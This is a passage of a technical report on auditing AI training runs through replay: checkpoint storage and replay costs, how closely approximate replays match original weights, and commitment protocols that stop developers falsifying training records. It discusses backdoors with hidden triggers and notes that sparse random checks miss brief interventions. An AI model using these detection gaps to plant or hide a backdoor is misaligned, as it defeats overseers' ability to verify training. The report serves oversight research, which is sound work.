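Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 35 billion. Replay is a realistic option for this model, because Microsoft AI made pretraining bitwise reproducible for a fixed hardware layout, configuration and software version, and accepted some loss of speed to do so. The estimate rests on these figures and assumptions:

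- Steps: the main phase covered 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million, which makes about 224,000 steps. The estimate leaves out 3.55 trillion tokens of later training.
- State size: the weights and both running averages are 32-bit numbers, so the state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 11.5 terabytes. The estimate treats the rest of the checkpoint, which includes a history of the scales for 8-bit arithmetic, as negligible.
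- Time per step: the run lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns, which was 10% of its total time. That leaves about 459 productive hours, or 7.4 seconds per step. The estimate assumes 8,192 GB200 GPUs and a replay that runs at the same speed.
- Prices: $5 per GPU-hour, which is a guess, and the same storage price as before.

A replayed step then costs 16.8 GPU-hours, or $84. Storing every state would take 2.6 exabytes (2.6 million terabytes) and cost $620 million a year. Storing just one state in every hundred would cost $31 million over five years, more than the roughly $19 million that the run's productive computing time cost. Keeping one checkpoint for five years costs as much as replaying 165 steps.

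The table gives the cheapest interval for different numbers of requests over five years. The waiting times are for a cluster as large as the original.

| Requests | Open-1B: interval | Total cost | Average wait | MAI-Base-1: interval | Total cost | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,670 steps | $1,900 | 6.5 hours | 8,600 steps | $0.7 million | 8.8 hours |
| 10 | 530 steps | $5,900 | 2 hours | 2,700 steps | $2.3 million | 2.8 hours |
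| 100 | 170 steps | $18,700 | 39 minutes | 860 steps | $7.2 million | 53 minutes |
| 1,000 | 53 steps | $58,600 | 12 minutes | 270 steps | $22.8 million | 17 minutes |

MAI-Base-1 has longer intervals partly because its run had more steps, but mainly because its r is almost ten times as large. Most of the difference in r comes from Open-1B's reproducible arithmetic, which slows each replayed step. At the speed of ordinary PyTorch, Open-1B's r would be about 115. MAI-Base-1 uses only 3.6% of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation per step relative to the size of the state, but each batch contains 28 times as many tokens as Open-1B's, so these two differences nearly cancel out.

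The storage price is the easiest assumption to change. Archival storage can be far cheaper, though it takes longer to return data. If archival storage cost a twentieth as much, the best intervals and the total costs would both fall by a factor of about 4.5.

### What the model leaves out

Every request has a fixed cost, because someone has to reserve the GPUs, start the software and load the checkpoint. On 8,192 GPUs, ten minutes of preparation costs $6,800, which is more than the average replay would cost with an interval of 100 steps. This fixed cost is the same for any k, so it doesn't affect the best interval, but it is a good reason to process requests in batches.

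Grouping requests also saves computation. The cost model counts each request as a separate replay, but a replay to step 180 also passes through step 137. For two random requests in the same interval, the auditor replays two-thirds of an interval on average if it handles them together, and a whole interval if it replays them separately. If all thousand requests for MAI-Base-1 came at once, rerunning all of pretraining would cost about $19 million, less than the $22.8 million in the table.

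Hardware may be the largest cost left out of the cost model. It is based on the auditor renting the right GPUs by the hour, but if those GPUs are obsolete, the developer may have to keep some. Reserving 48 H100s for five years at $3 an hour each would cost $6.3 million, four times as much as storing every state of Open-1B. A developer that already owns the GPUs would pay less.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a replay fails. If undetected corruption affected 0.015% of steps, the rate at which Google confirmed corruption in its Gemini 2.5 run, about 18% of requests at an interval of 2,700 steps would return weights that the original run never had. A simple correction is to add the expected loss to the cost of each step, so that c becomes c + qL, where q is the chance of corruption per step and L is what a failed request costs the auditor. For a loss of $1 million, qL is $150,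 which is more than the $84 of computing, and the best interval for ten requests falls from 2,700 to about 1,600 steps.

Any slowdown that determinism causes in the original run is a separate cost, and the developer pays it even if no auditor asks for a replay. For MAI-Base-1, each 1% of slowdown costs about $190,000. For Open-1B, the slowdown cost about $80,000, more than any of its totals in the table. A developer that wants determinism for debugging anyway doesn't need to count this cost against replay.

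Keeping the training data for replay adds little storage. All 30 trillion tokens, stored in their exact order at four bytes each, take up 120 terabytes, about as much as ten of MAI-Base-1's checkpoints.

### Making checkpoints smaller

A developer can also cut storage costs by saving less in each checkpoint. The table shows what different formats would save for MAI-Base-1, with sizes calculated from the number formats rather than measured.

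| What the developer saves | Size | Enough for an exact replay? |
|---|---|---|
| Full state in 32 bits | 11.5 TB | Yes |
| The same with lossless compression | about 9.6 TB | Yes |
| 32-bit weights, 16-bit running averages | 7.7 TB | No |
| Weights only, 16 bits | 1.9 TB | No |
| The same with lossless compression | about 1.3 TB | No |
| Weights only, 8 bits | 1.0 TB | No |

Lossless compression saves little on a full state because most of the digits look random. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough size) and 23 for the remaining digits. If the weights follow a bell curve, most have similar exponents, and a good code can store the exponent in about 2.5 bits on average. The other 24 bits hardly compress, so the number shrinks from 32 bits to about 26.5, or by 17%. A 16-bit weight in the BF16 format also has eight exponent bits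 but only seven bits for the remaining digits, so it shrinks by about a third. The estimate for the full state assumes that the running averages compress as well as the weights. Even then, 17% less storage shortens the best interval by only 9%.

A developer could also store only the differences between successive checkpoints. This works for 16-bit weights that barely move. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes a change of less than 0.00006. Open-1B's learning rate falls to 0.000045 by the end of training, and AdamW usually moves a weight by less than the learning rate. Late in training, a weight of 0.02 will therefore usually stay exactly the same from one step to the next, and the developer only needs to record the weights that changed. At the peak learning rate, which is ten times as high, many more weights change at every step.

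Storing differences saves much less space when each checkpoint holds the full state. The running averages take in a new gradient at every step, so practically all of these 32-bit numbers change, and their last digits change unpredictably. Over hundreds of steps, most of the weights change too. Losing one difference in a chain also makes every later state unreadable until the next complete copy.

The choice of optimizer can reduce checkpoint size more than compression does. DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, which keeps one running average per weight, while AdamW keeps two. If the weights and averages are all 32-bit numbers, the state of the larger V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up about 12.8 terabytes, compared with 19.2 for AdamW.

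Weights-only snapshots save the most and are enough for many audits. Microsoft AI already runs most of the model's arithmetic on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a 16-bit snapshot should behave almost exactly like the original. The developer would have to keep a few sensitive parts, such as the weights that choose the experts, in 32 bits. A snapshot every 1,000 steps would cost about $520,000 over five years. An auditor could test these snapshots without any replay, and request one only where the results change sharply. For a large model, combining sparse full-state checkpoints with more frequent weights-only snapshots looks like the best value.

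### How Flor decides when to save

Flor, the software that Garcia and colleagues built for replaying training runs, has a different goal from the cost model. It limits how much saving slows down the original run, and takes no account of the price of storage or the number of later requests. After each epoch, it saves a checkpoint if:

(time to save) / (time to compute an epoch) < 0.0667 × (epochs so far) / (checkpoints so far + 1)

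The number 0.0667 is the slowdown limit, which the user can change. If an epoch takes 100 seconds and saving takes 5, the ratio is 0.05, so Flor saves after every epoch. If saving takes 22 seconds, Flor first saves after the fourth epoch, then after the seventh and the tenth. A second condition ensures that recording and replaying a run takes less time than training twice, but it matters only if the user allows a slowdown of more than about 42%.

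Saving after every epoch would have slowed two fine-tuning workloads, which had large models and very short epochs, by 91% and 28%. The rule kept both slowdowns below the limit. Across all eight workloads, the average slowdown was 1.74%. Flor keeps the slowdown low by copying the state out of GPU memory and letting a separate process write it to disk while training continues. Without this background writing, the average was 4.76%.

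Microsoft AI uses a similar method at a much larger scale. Its software copies the state to the host computers' memory, writes it to storage in the background, and starts the next checkpoint as soon as the previous one finishes. This is meant to limit the work lost when hardware fails. A developer with such a system probably writes many more checkpoints during the run than it would want to keep for years.

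The developer can therefore choose the replay interval after training, by deciding which checkpoints to delete. This is better than fixing the interval in advance, because the developer can keep checkpoints close together where the loss jumped or a test score changed, and far apart elsewhere. A later section covers how long the developer has to keep them.

### Replaying several segments at once

Replaying different intervals in parallel doesn't reduce the total amount of computation, but it does shorten the wait.

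The speed-up depends on how evenly the segments divide among the GPUs. When Garcia and colleagues replayed an image classifier's 200 epochs on 16 GPUs, some GPUs had to process 13 epochs, which limited the speed-up to 200/13, or 15.4. The measured speed-up was close to this limit. The two fine-tuning workloads had only six segments each because Flor had saved so few checkpoints. On four GPUs, two had to replay two segments each, so the replay took at least a third as long as on one GPU.

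Open-1B can be replayed on a single device, so 810 H100s could each replay one interval. Most would finish in about 25 hours, but those replaying the end of the run, where batches are larger, would take about 50. MAI-Base-1 is harder to split up because its reproducibility depends on a fixed hardware layout. Each segment would need its own cluster with that layout, so replaying four segments at once could take about 33,000 GPUs.

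An auditor should save some of the states that a replay passes through, since storing them temporarily costs much less than recomputing them. Keeping a full state of MAI-Base-1 for a month costs about $230, less than replaying three steps.

Suppose a behavior is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, 2,700 steps later. The auditor replays the interval once and saves the full state every 100 steps. If the behavior appeared once and stayed, a binary search over the saved states finds the right 100 steps in five tests. The auditor then replays those 100 steps, saves only the weights at each step, and finds the exact step in about seven more tests. The whole search replays at most 2,800 steps and costs about $235,000, plus the tests and a small amount of storage.

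Replaying a reinforcement learning run should take less compute than the original run if the developer logged the rollouts. The largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 GPUs to generate rollouts and 768 to update the weights. A replay from logged rollouts needs only the 768, about 16% of the total.

### A few states or the whole run

An auditor who wants the state at every step has to replay every step, which takes about as much computing as the original training. For MAI-Base-1, that is 3.8 million GPU-hours, or about $19 million. Storing more checkpoints lets more clusters share the work but doesn't lower the total cost of computing. An auditor who wants only ten states would pay about $1.1 million for computing, plus a similar amount for storage.

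Even replaying the whole run once costs far less than storing every state. Storage would be cheaper only if auditors expected to replay all of Open-1B more than 16 times in five years, or all of MAI-Base-1 more than 165 times. Storing only the weights at every step would lower the MAI-Base-1 figure to about 28, still far more replays than anyone is likely to need.

Running even a short test on 224,000 replayed versions of a model could take more compute than the replay itself, so an auditor who studies behavior will normally pick a small number of steps. Someone who wants to verify the training record has more reason to cover the whole run, although checking a random sample of intervals takes less compute.

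## How close are approximately reproduced weights, and which audit questions can they answer?

A short approximate replay from a stored checkpoint can end very close to the original weights. A full rerun with the same starting weights and the same batches can end almost as far from the original weights as an unrelated model would, yet still get nearly the same benchmark scores. An auditor can therefore use approximate weights to learn a lot about what the model could do in general, but much less about any single answer it would have given.

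### Measures of closeness

The most direct comparison is the distance between the original weights w and the replayed weights w′:

distance = √(sum of (w − w′)² over all weights)

This number means little by itself because it depends on the size of the model. Researchers usually divide it by a reference distance, such as the distance between two models trained independently. The other common measures compare what the models do:

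- Loss on held-out text, which neither model saw in training, measures how well each model predicts on average.
- A benchmark score is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly.
- Agreement on individual answers is the share of questions to which both models give the same answer, right or wrong.
- The date of a behavior is the first training step at which a model passes a chosen test for it.

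Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units. One has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2, and the other has weights of −3 and 5. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, 2, −3, 5) to (−3, 5, 1, 2), but the network's output stays the same for every input. The two lists are 7.1 apart, farther than either is from zero (6.2).

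Models with the same accuracy can make different predictions. Two classifiers that each label about 90% of images correctly might disagree on none of them or on 20%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this disagreement on a small image classifier with about 90% accuracy. They trained it 100 times for each source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, but two models typically disagreed on 10.7% of the images. Pairs of small language models disagreed on 17.3% of their predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues changed only the type of GPU, overall accuracy was again similar but the predictions were very different.

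A score also measures only the abilities that the test covers. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained a group of models on a trillion tokens each and then extended them to handle longer texts. Training loss, loss on held-out text and 16 short-text benchmarks all failed to predict which models would do well on texts of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens.

### How small differences grow

The smallest possible difference in weights can matter if it comes early enough in training. Summers and Dinneen trained a classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing the last bit of one weight. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but only about 0.1 by the end of training. When they repeated this with many different weights, the finished models varied about as much as models with entirely different starting weights.

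A replay normally starts in the middle of a run, where training is less sensitive to small changes than at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier partway through training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions deterministically on the same batches. They then blended the two finished models' weights in different proportions and measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss of the blends rose above that of the two models. A barrier near zero suggests that the models are variants of one solution. Changing one weight at the very start reliably produced a high barrier, but changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

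Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the models differed only in the order of their hidden units, as in the example above. Rearranging the units to match did not lower the barriers, so the models had probably learned different functions.

Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting the randomness vary, and the finished models differed almost as much as if it had varied from the start. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same, while Summers and Dinneen let in new randomness at every later step. The experiments also measured similarity differently, and models with no loss barrier between them can still give different answers to individual questions. Like Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a replay on different hardware introduces new differences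 at every step, although rounding changes a step much less than reshuffling the data does.

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on five tasks, starting from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable. They also found little or no relation between weight distance and loss barrier in fine-tuned language models, although the two were closely related in image classifiers. An auditor of a language model should therefore test behavior as well as measure weight distance. The auditor also can't predict the final difference from the first few steps, because neither weight distance nor loss barrier grew at a steady exponential rate.

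Reinforcement learning can add another source of divergence if the replayed model generates its own rollouts instead of using logged ones. A tiny difference in one probability can change a word, and the replay then trains on different text from the original run.

### Reproduction error

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far replays end from the original weights. Each replay ran from one saved copy of the weights to the next. The normalized reproduction error is:

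error = (largest distance between replayed and saved weights) ÷ (distance between two independently trained models)

A small image classifier was trained for 78,000 steps, and the training run was then replayed with the same starting weights, batches and settings. An error of 0 means the replay matched the original perfectly, and an error near 1 means it ended about as far from the original as an unrelated model.

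| Length of each replay | Normalized reproduction error |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 |

Restarting from a saved copy evidently matters a great deal. If each step had added an independent error of 0.001 and training had not amplified these errors, the total after 78,000 steps would have been about 0.28 (0.001 × √78,000). The measured error was more than three times as large, so training must have amplified the differences.

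The error rose with the interval between saved copies. When a copy was saved about once per epoch, or every 390 steps, the error was still below the 0.569 of the deterministic full rerun. Deterministic operations also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they didn't reduce the error for a second, larger classifier. Jia and colleagues think PyTorch's settings didn't control the main source of randomness in that model.

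Over intervals of 12 steps, the learning rate had little effect on the error until it reached 1, when the error increased sharply. Training was probably unstable at that rate, so a small difference could lead to different weights within a few steps. Most language models are trained with far lower learning rates, but also with different optimizers, so the same threshold can't be assumed for them.

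The distance between independent models is a lenient yardstick for a short replay, because a single step hardly moves the weights. An error of 0.001 could be a large part of that movement. A stricter measure is:

relative error = (distance between replayed and original weights) ÷ (distance the original weights moved during the interval)

A relative error of 0.01 means the replay recovered nearly all of the change in the weights from the starting checkpoint. If the error is close to 1, the replayed weights are about as far from the original weights as that checkpoint was.

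There is less evidence on short replays of large language models. The closest evidence is Rhyner and colleagues' 200-step comparison of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, but it gives differences in loss, which can't show how far apart the weights were.

### How much complete runs vary

Researchers have repeated full language-model training runs many times, mostly with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed gave the model different starting weights and a different data order, whereas an approximate rerun keeps both the same. However, Summers and Dinneen found that the source of a difference hardly affected how much the finished models varied. The PolyPythias runs may therefore be a fair guide to a full rerun, though they overstate how much a short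 replay would differ from the original.

Benchmark accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model, which had loss spikes and ended with unusually low scores. Their weights had begun to develop differently from those of the other runs long before their scores fell.

Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

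κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Models trained from different seeds agreed with a κ of about 0.5 from step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally common answers, two models guessing at random would agree 25% of the time, so a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. A distant checkpoint from the same run is no better a substitute, since checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 10,000 also agreed with the final model at a κ of about 0.5.

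The training step at which a behavior appears can vary even more. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same 50 Pythia runs to find when each model learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but at different steps, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

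These jumps occurred because attention heads had learned which earlier tokens to attend to, such as the token that followed the previous occurrence of the same number. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, which gave it most of the ability. In a separate experiment on artificial data, models with different seeds learned the parts of one task in different orders.

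Other developments keep to a schedule. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow again. They appear after a number of steps that depends on the batch size B and the context length C (the number of tokens the model reads at once):

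steps ≈ 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 128 texts of 1,024 tokens in each batch, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 1,300 steps. The researchers trained six configurations with three seeds each, and the seed hardly changed when the heads formed. This timing may have been much more regular than in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues because induction heads rely on repetition, which is common in ordinary text, while those tests used single prompts that required particular combinations of heads. Auditors usually care about narrow behaviors, so they should expect less predictable timing unless they have evidence to the contrary.

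### Google's reproduction of Olmo 3 7B

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of a training recipe on different chips. Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GPUs with PyTorch. Google repeated the full training on its own TPU chips with MaxText, its own training software. The recipe was not exactly the same, because Google used one learning-rate schedule where Ai2 had joined two, and it trained on the publicly released version of the data.

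Google started from Ai2's original starting weights and trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in about 1.41 million steps. The loss followed Ai2's published curve throughout and matched it at the end. Google also repeated the second stage of training and reports that both the loss and the results on held-out tests matched.

The held-out tests were necessary. At one point the new run seemed to be doing better than Ai2's, but only because a data loader bug had let the model memorize text. An auditor who compared only training losses might have concluded that the replay had succeeded, or even improved on the original.

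A matching loss curve can support the claim that someone followed a similar recipe, but it cannot identify the starting weights or even the exact architecture. In the same project, Google trained a second model from different random starting weights for about 50,000 steps, and its loss also stayed close to Ai2's curve. In another experiment, Google changed the attention layers from 32 heads to 16 larger ones, and the loss matched that of the original design for 120 billion tokens.

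Before training, Google checked that MaxText computed the same function as the original software. With identical weights and texts of 8,192 tokens, the two programs agreed on the most likely next token 98.75% of the time. Different software may therefore change about one prediction in 80 even if the weights are the same, so auditors who compare individual answers should run both models on the same software and hardware.

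Restarts within Google's own run were far more exact. After a machine failed, the resumed run repeated 127 steps, and the logged losses matched to three decimal places. This is consistent with a bitwise replay but doesn't prove one.

Google has not yet run the third stage, which trains the model on long texts, or the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Given Ai2's finding about long texts, good results in the first two stages are weak evidence about the third. Many behaviors that concern auditors, such as refusing dangerous requests, depend on the later training.

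### Which questions an approximate replay can answer

The table assumes that the records are honest and that a short replay starts from a genuine full-state checkpoint.

| Audit question | Short approximate replay | Full approximate rerun |
|---|---|---|
| How capable was the model at this step? | Usually enough | Often enough for broad averages |
| When did a behavior appear? | Enough for an estimate within the interval | Not enough |
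| What effect did a batch of data have? | Enough for an average effect, with repeats | Rarely practical |
| Would the model have given this harmful answer? | Enough for a probability, not for the exact text | Weak evidence |
| Did the model have a rare backdoor? | May find one, cannot rule one out | May find one, cannot rule one out |
| Are these the original weights? | Can show a close relation, not identity | Not enough |

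An estimate of overall capability tolerates the most error in the weights, because the test itself is imprecise. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, much more than the 0.2 points by which Summers and Dinneen's classifiers varied. The test setup can also affect the score more than the replay does. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy changed by up to nine points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs. Estimates tolerate less error for a capability that the model was just acquiring, because a small difference in the weights could then change the score from very low to high.

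A short replay between stored checkpoints makes it easier to tell when a model acquired a behavior, because the checkpoints limit the error. Suppose a behavior is absent at step 1,000, present at step 2,000, and permanent once it appears. The original model must have acquired it between those steps. If an approximate replay acquires it at step 1,430, the original may have done so somewhat earlier or later, but still within that interval. If the replay reaches step 2,000 without acquiring it, the auditor knows the replay has failed to date the behavior. A full rerun has no such limits, and might acquire the behavior tens of thousands of steps from when the original did, or never.

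A temporary behavior, such as the possible peak in OLMo-3-7B-Think near step 200 of reinforcement learning, is harder to date because it may not appear in either neighboring checkpoint. If the peak reappears in an approximate replay, that is good evidence that it was real, but its absence wouldn't rule out a peak in the original run.

To measure the effect of a data batch, an auditor can train from the same checkpoint with and without the batch and compare the results. Both runs are new, so neither has to match the original exactly. However, removing the batch also introduces a small disturbance, which training may amplify into differences unrelated to the batch's content. Even bitwise replay doesn't prevent this, so the auditor has to repeat both versions with small random variations and compare the averages. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, detecting an effect of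 0.1 points at two standard errors takes about 32 runs of each version. This comparison estimates the batch's average effect from that checkpoint. To find exactly how the batch changed the original weights at one step, the auditor needs the original state and a bitwise replay of that step.

Reproducing a single harmful answer takes much more precision. A model writes one token at a time, so one changed token can alter everything after it. If the 98.75% agreement in Google's test applied independently to each token, identical weights on two different systems would produce the same 200-token answer only about 8% of the time. An auditor can still ask the replayed model the same question many times. If 30 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the original probably gave such answers occasionally too. But to establish that the original would have written a particular text, the auditor needs the original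 weights, software and sampling seed.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the trigger is in the logged data and an approximate replay covers the steps where the original model learned the backdoor, the replayed model may well learn it again. It will also keep any backdoor already present in its starting checkpoint, at least at first. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance, and the model will score normally on a benchmark that doesn't include it. If someone added the backdoor outside the recorded training, replaying the record will produce a model without it, so testing the replayed model can't show whether the original has a backdoor.

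The strictest audit question is whether two files contain the same weights, and proving that requires matching hashes. A normalized distance of 0.001 is strong evidence that two models share most of their training, since independently trained models are typically about 1 apart. Jia and colleagues accept a replay if its distance is below a threshold set between the largest honest error and the distance between unrelated models. But an edited copy of the original could also fall below the threshold, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

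### Repeating the replay to get a range

Several approximate replays give a range of results, while a single replay doesn't show how much its result might have varied. If the auditor's software is deterministic, rerunning it unchanged will produce the same weights, so the auditor must change something each time. They could use a different GPU, group the sums differently, or alter the last digit of a few starting weights.

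If the original run is like one more draw from the same distribution, the chance that its score falls outside the range of n replays is:

chance outside the range = 2 ÷ (n + 1)

The chance is 20% with nine replays, and reducing it to 5% takes 39 replays. For a model like MAI-Base-1, with the prices assumed earlier and an interval of 2,700 steps, nine replays to a typical step would cost about $1 million, and 39 replays would cost about $4.4 million. A few replays are therefore reasonable for an important question about a large model, but a tight statistical guarantee is expensive.

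The formula fails if all the replays share an error. For example, if the auditor's GPUs round differently from the developer's, every replay may drift in the same direction. The replayed weights would then be close to one another but not to the original weights.

The auditor should also look at every result, not only the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model new random weights in its last layers 80 times and continued training it on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored near 0% because they hadn't learned to answer in the right format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, so the average described neither group. The split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring method hadn't created it. A larger version of the model scored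 around or above 25% with every seed.

If a behavior is absent from all the replays, the number of replays limits what the auditor can conclude. With ten replays, the behavior could still occur in up to 26% of such runs, at 95% confidence.

### Checking the next stored checkpoint

An auditor can measure the reproduction error directly by continuing the replay to the next stored checkpoint. In the earlier example, an auditor who wants step 137 would save the replayed weights there and continue to step 200, where a checkpoint is stored. The auditor can then calculate the relative error between the replayed and stored weights at step 200 and run the test intended for step 137 on both. If they disagree on 2% of the answers, it is reasonable to guess that the replayed and original weights at step 137 would disagree on a similar or smaller share.

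It is only a guess, because two runs can separate and come back together. If the loss has a simple valley shape, each step might reduce the distance between two runs by 10%. A difference of 1 at step 110 would then shrink to less than 0.0001 by step 200. Real training also has directions in which nothing reduces the difference, so differences in the full state are less likely to disappear completely, though differences in behavior can disappear much more easily.

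Experiments support this objection. The two classifiers that Summers and Dinneen started one bit apart differed by more than ten points of accuracy after three epochs, but by only about 0.1 points at the end. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) traces how the internal structure of a small model develops. It reports that four seeds ended with a very similar overall structure, but that two of them went through a stage in which a group of tokens separated from the rest, and the other two never did. An auditor who compared only the finished models would have missed this difference.

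Both examples cover whole training runs, and the classifiers separated at the most sensitive stage. Over 100 steps in the middle of a run, two runs have less time to separate and reconverge. Close agreement in the weights and optimizer state at step 200 is therefore fairly good evidence about step 137, especially for broad capabilities. Agreement on a benchmark score alone is much weaker evidence, and neither kind of agreement can rule out a brief change in a narrow behavior.

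The developer can strengthen the check by recording more during the original run. The log entry described earlier already includes the loss, the gradient norm and the size of the weight change at every step, so the auditor can see whether the replay departs from the original before step 137. The developer could also choose 10,000 weights at random and log their values at every step. This would take 40 kilobytes per step, or about 9 gigabytes for all of MAI-Base-1's main phase, which is less than a thousandth of one full-state checkpoint. The auditor could use this sample to estimate the weight distance at every step, but could miss a change confined to a few weights.

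Such a log also helps when the replay's endpoint doesn't match the original's. If the replay follows the logged values until step 180 and then diverges, a chip fault or an unlogged change at step 180 may be the cause, and the weights from step 137 may still be good enough to use.

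## How can an auditor know that a replay shows what really happened?

A replay is good evidence of what happened only if the developer committed to its records, with no way to change them later, before it knew which parts an auditor would check. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset it had promised not to use. When an auditor asks for the records, the developer could train a second model without that dataset and hand over the second run's checkpoints, batches and settings. Every step would replay bit for bit, because the second run took place, but the auditor would have checked the wrong run.

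The auditor can expose this trick by comparing the end of the record with the released model, since the two runs end at different weights. But a developer with enough time could also invent a history that ends at the right weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives a crude example, in which the developer claims that the released weights were the random starting weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes another, in which the developer reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended. An auditor can prevent both by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known program. To prevent subtler inventions, the auditor has to make the developer commit to the whole record early.

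### Commit first, choose the steps later

The ReplayAudit protocol of Xia and colleagues puts the steps of an audit in a strict order. For a run of 200 steps, it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hands over hashes of the settings, the starting state and the dataset. The two sides also agree on how the auditor will select steps.
2. During training, the developer writes a record of each step, much like the log entry shown earlier, and computes a commitment from it. It also saves a full-state checkpoint every few steps.
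3. After step 200, the developer seals the run by handing over the last commitment and a hash of the final weights.
4. Only then does the auditor draw the random numbers that select the steps to check.
5. The developer hands over the checkpoints, batches and records for those steps. The auditor compares them with the commitments, replays the steps and compares the results.

Each commitment also depends on the one before it:

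c(i) = hash(record of step i, salt)

The record of step i contains a hash of c(i−1), and the salt is the random value from the earlier log entry. If the developer later changes the record of step 50, c(50) changes, which changes the record of step 51, and so on up to c(200). The auditor already holds c(200), so they can detect a change to any of the 200 records.

The developer must not be able to predict the random numbers. ReplayAudit's design takes them from drand, a public service that regularly publishes random values, and mixes the first value published after the seal with c(200). The auditor must accept only one seal per run, or the developer could submit several and keep the one with the most convenient selection. In their trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues generated the random numbers on their own computer after sealing, so it did not test drand.

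Under the protocol, the audit fails if the developer can't produce a checkpoint or record that the auditor has selected. If the auditor's own software crashes, the result is inconclusive.

If the hash of a regenerated state matches the sealed hash for its step, the state is as good as a stored copy, because the auditor would have to check a stored copy against the same hash.

A hash can show that a record has not changed since the developer sealed it, but not that the record was true. If the developer sealed invented numbers, the auditor will find out only by recomputing them. A developer that seals its records only at the end of a run can rewrite them at any time until then. For a run that lasts months, the developer could hand over its latest commitment every day, which would leave it at most a day to rewrite any record.

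The auditor should still wait until the end of the run before checking any steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company can learn from early checks how often and where the auditor looks, then cheat where it seems least likely to be caught.

### How many steps to check

Suppose the developer falsified k of N steps, and the auditor checks s steps chosen at random. The chance that the auditor misses every falsified step is a product of k fractions:

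chance of missing all = (N − s)/N × (N − s − 1)/(N − 1) × …

With 200 steps, ten checks and five falsified steps, this is:

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196 = 0.77

The auditor therefore finds at least one falsified step 23% of the time. The table also gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one.

| Falsified steps out of 200 | Chance of finding one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
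|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 41 |

In practice the auditor does better than this, because replaying to a selected step also checks the steps between it and the last checkpoint. Xia and colleagues calculated that in a run with five skipped updates and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks would cover at least one skipped update 55% of the time.

On a large model, the auditor will usually check whole replay intervals. With 2,700 steps between checkpoints, MAI-Base-1's main phase has about 83 intervals. Replaying ten of them would cost about $2.3 million at the prices assumed earlier and would have a 12% chance of catching a single falsified step. If the developer had falsified steps in ten different intervals, the chance of catching at least one would be 74%.

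Random checks therefore usually catch widespread cheating but often miss a brief intervention. Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, with the computation divided into small blocks. If the company skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 87% of the time. If it altered a tenth of the weights once, checking half of the blocks would expose it only 50% of the time. A backdoor may need only a few training examples, so it is among the hardest things to find this way.

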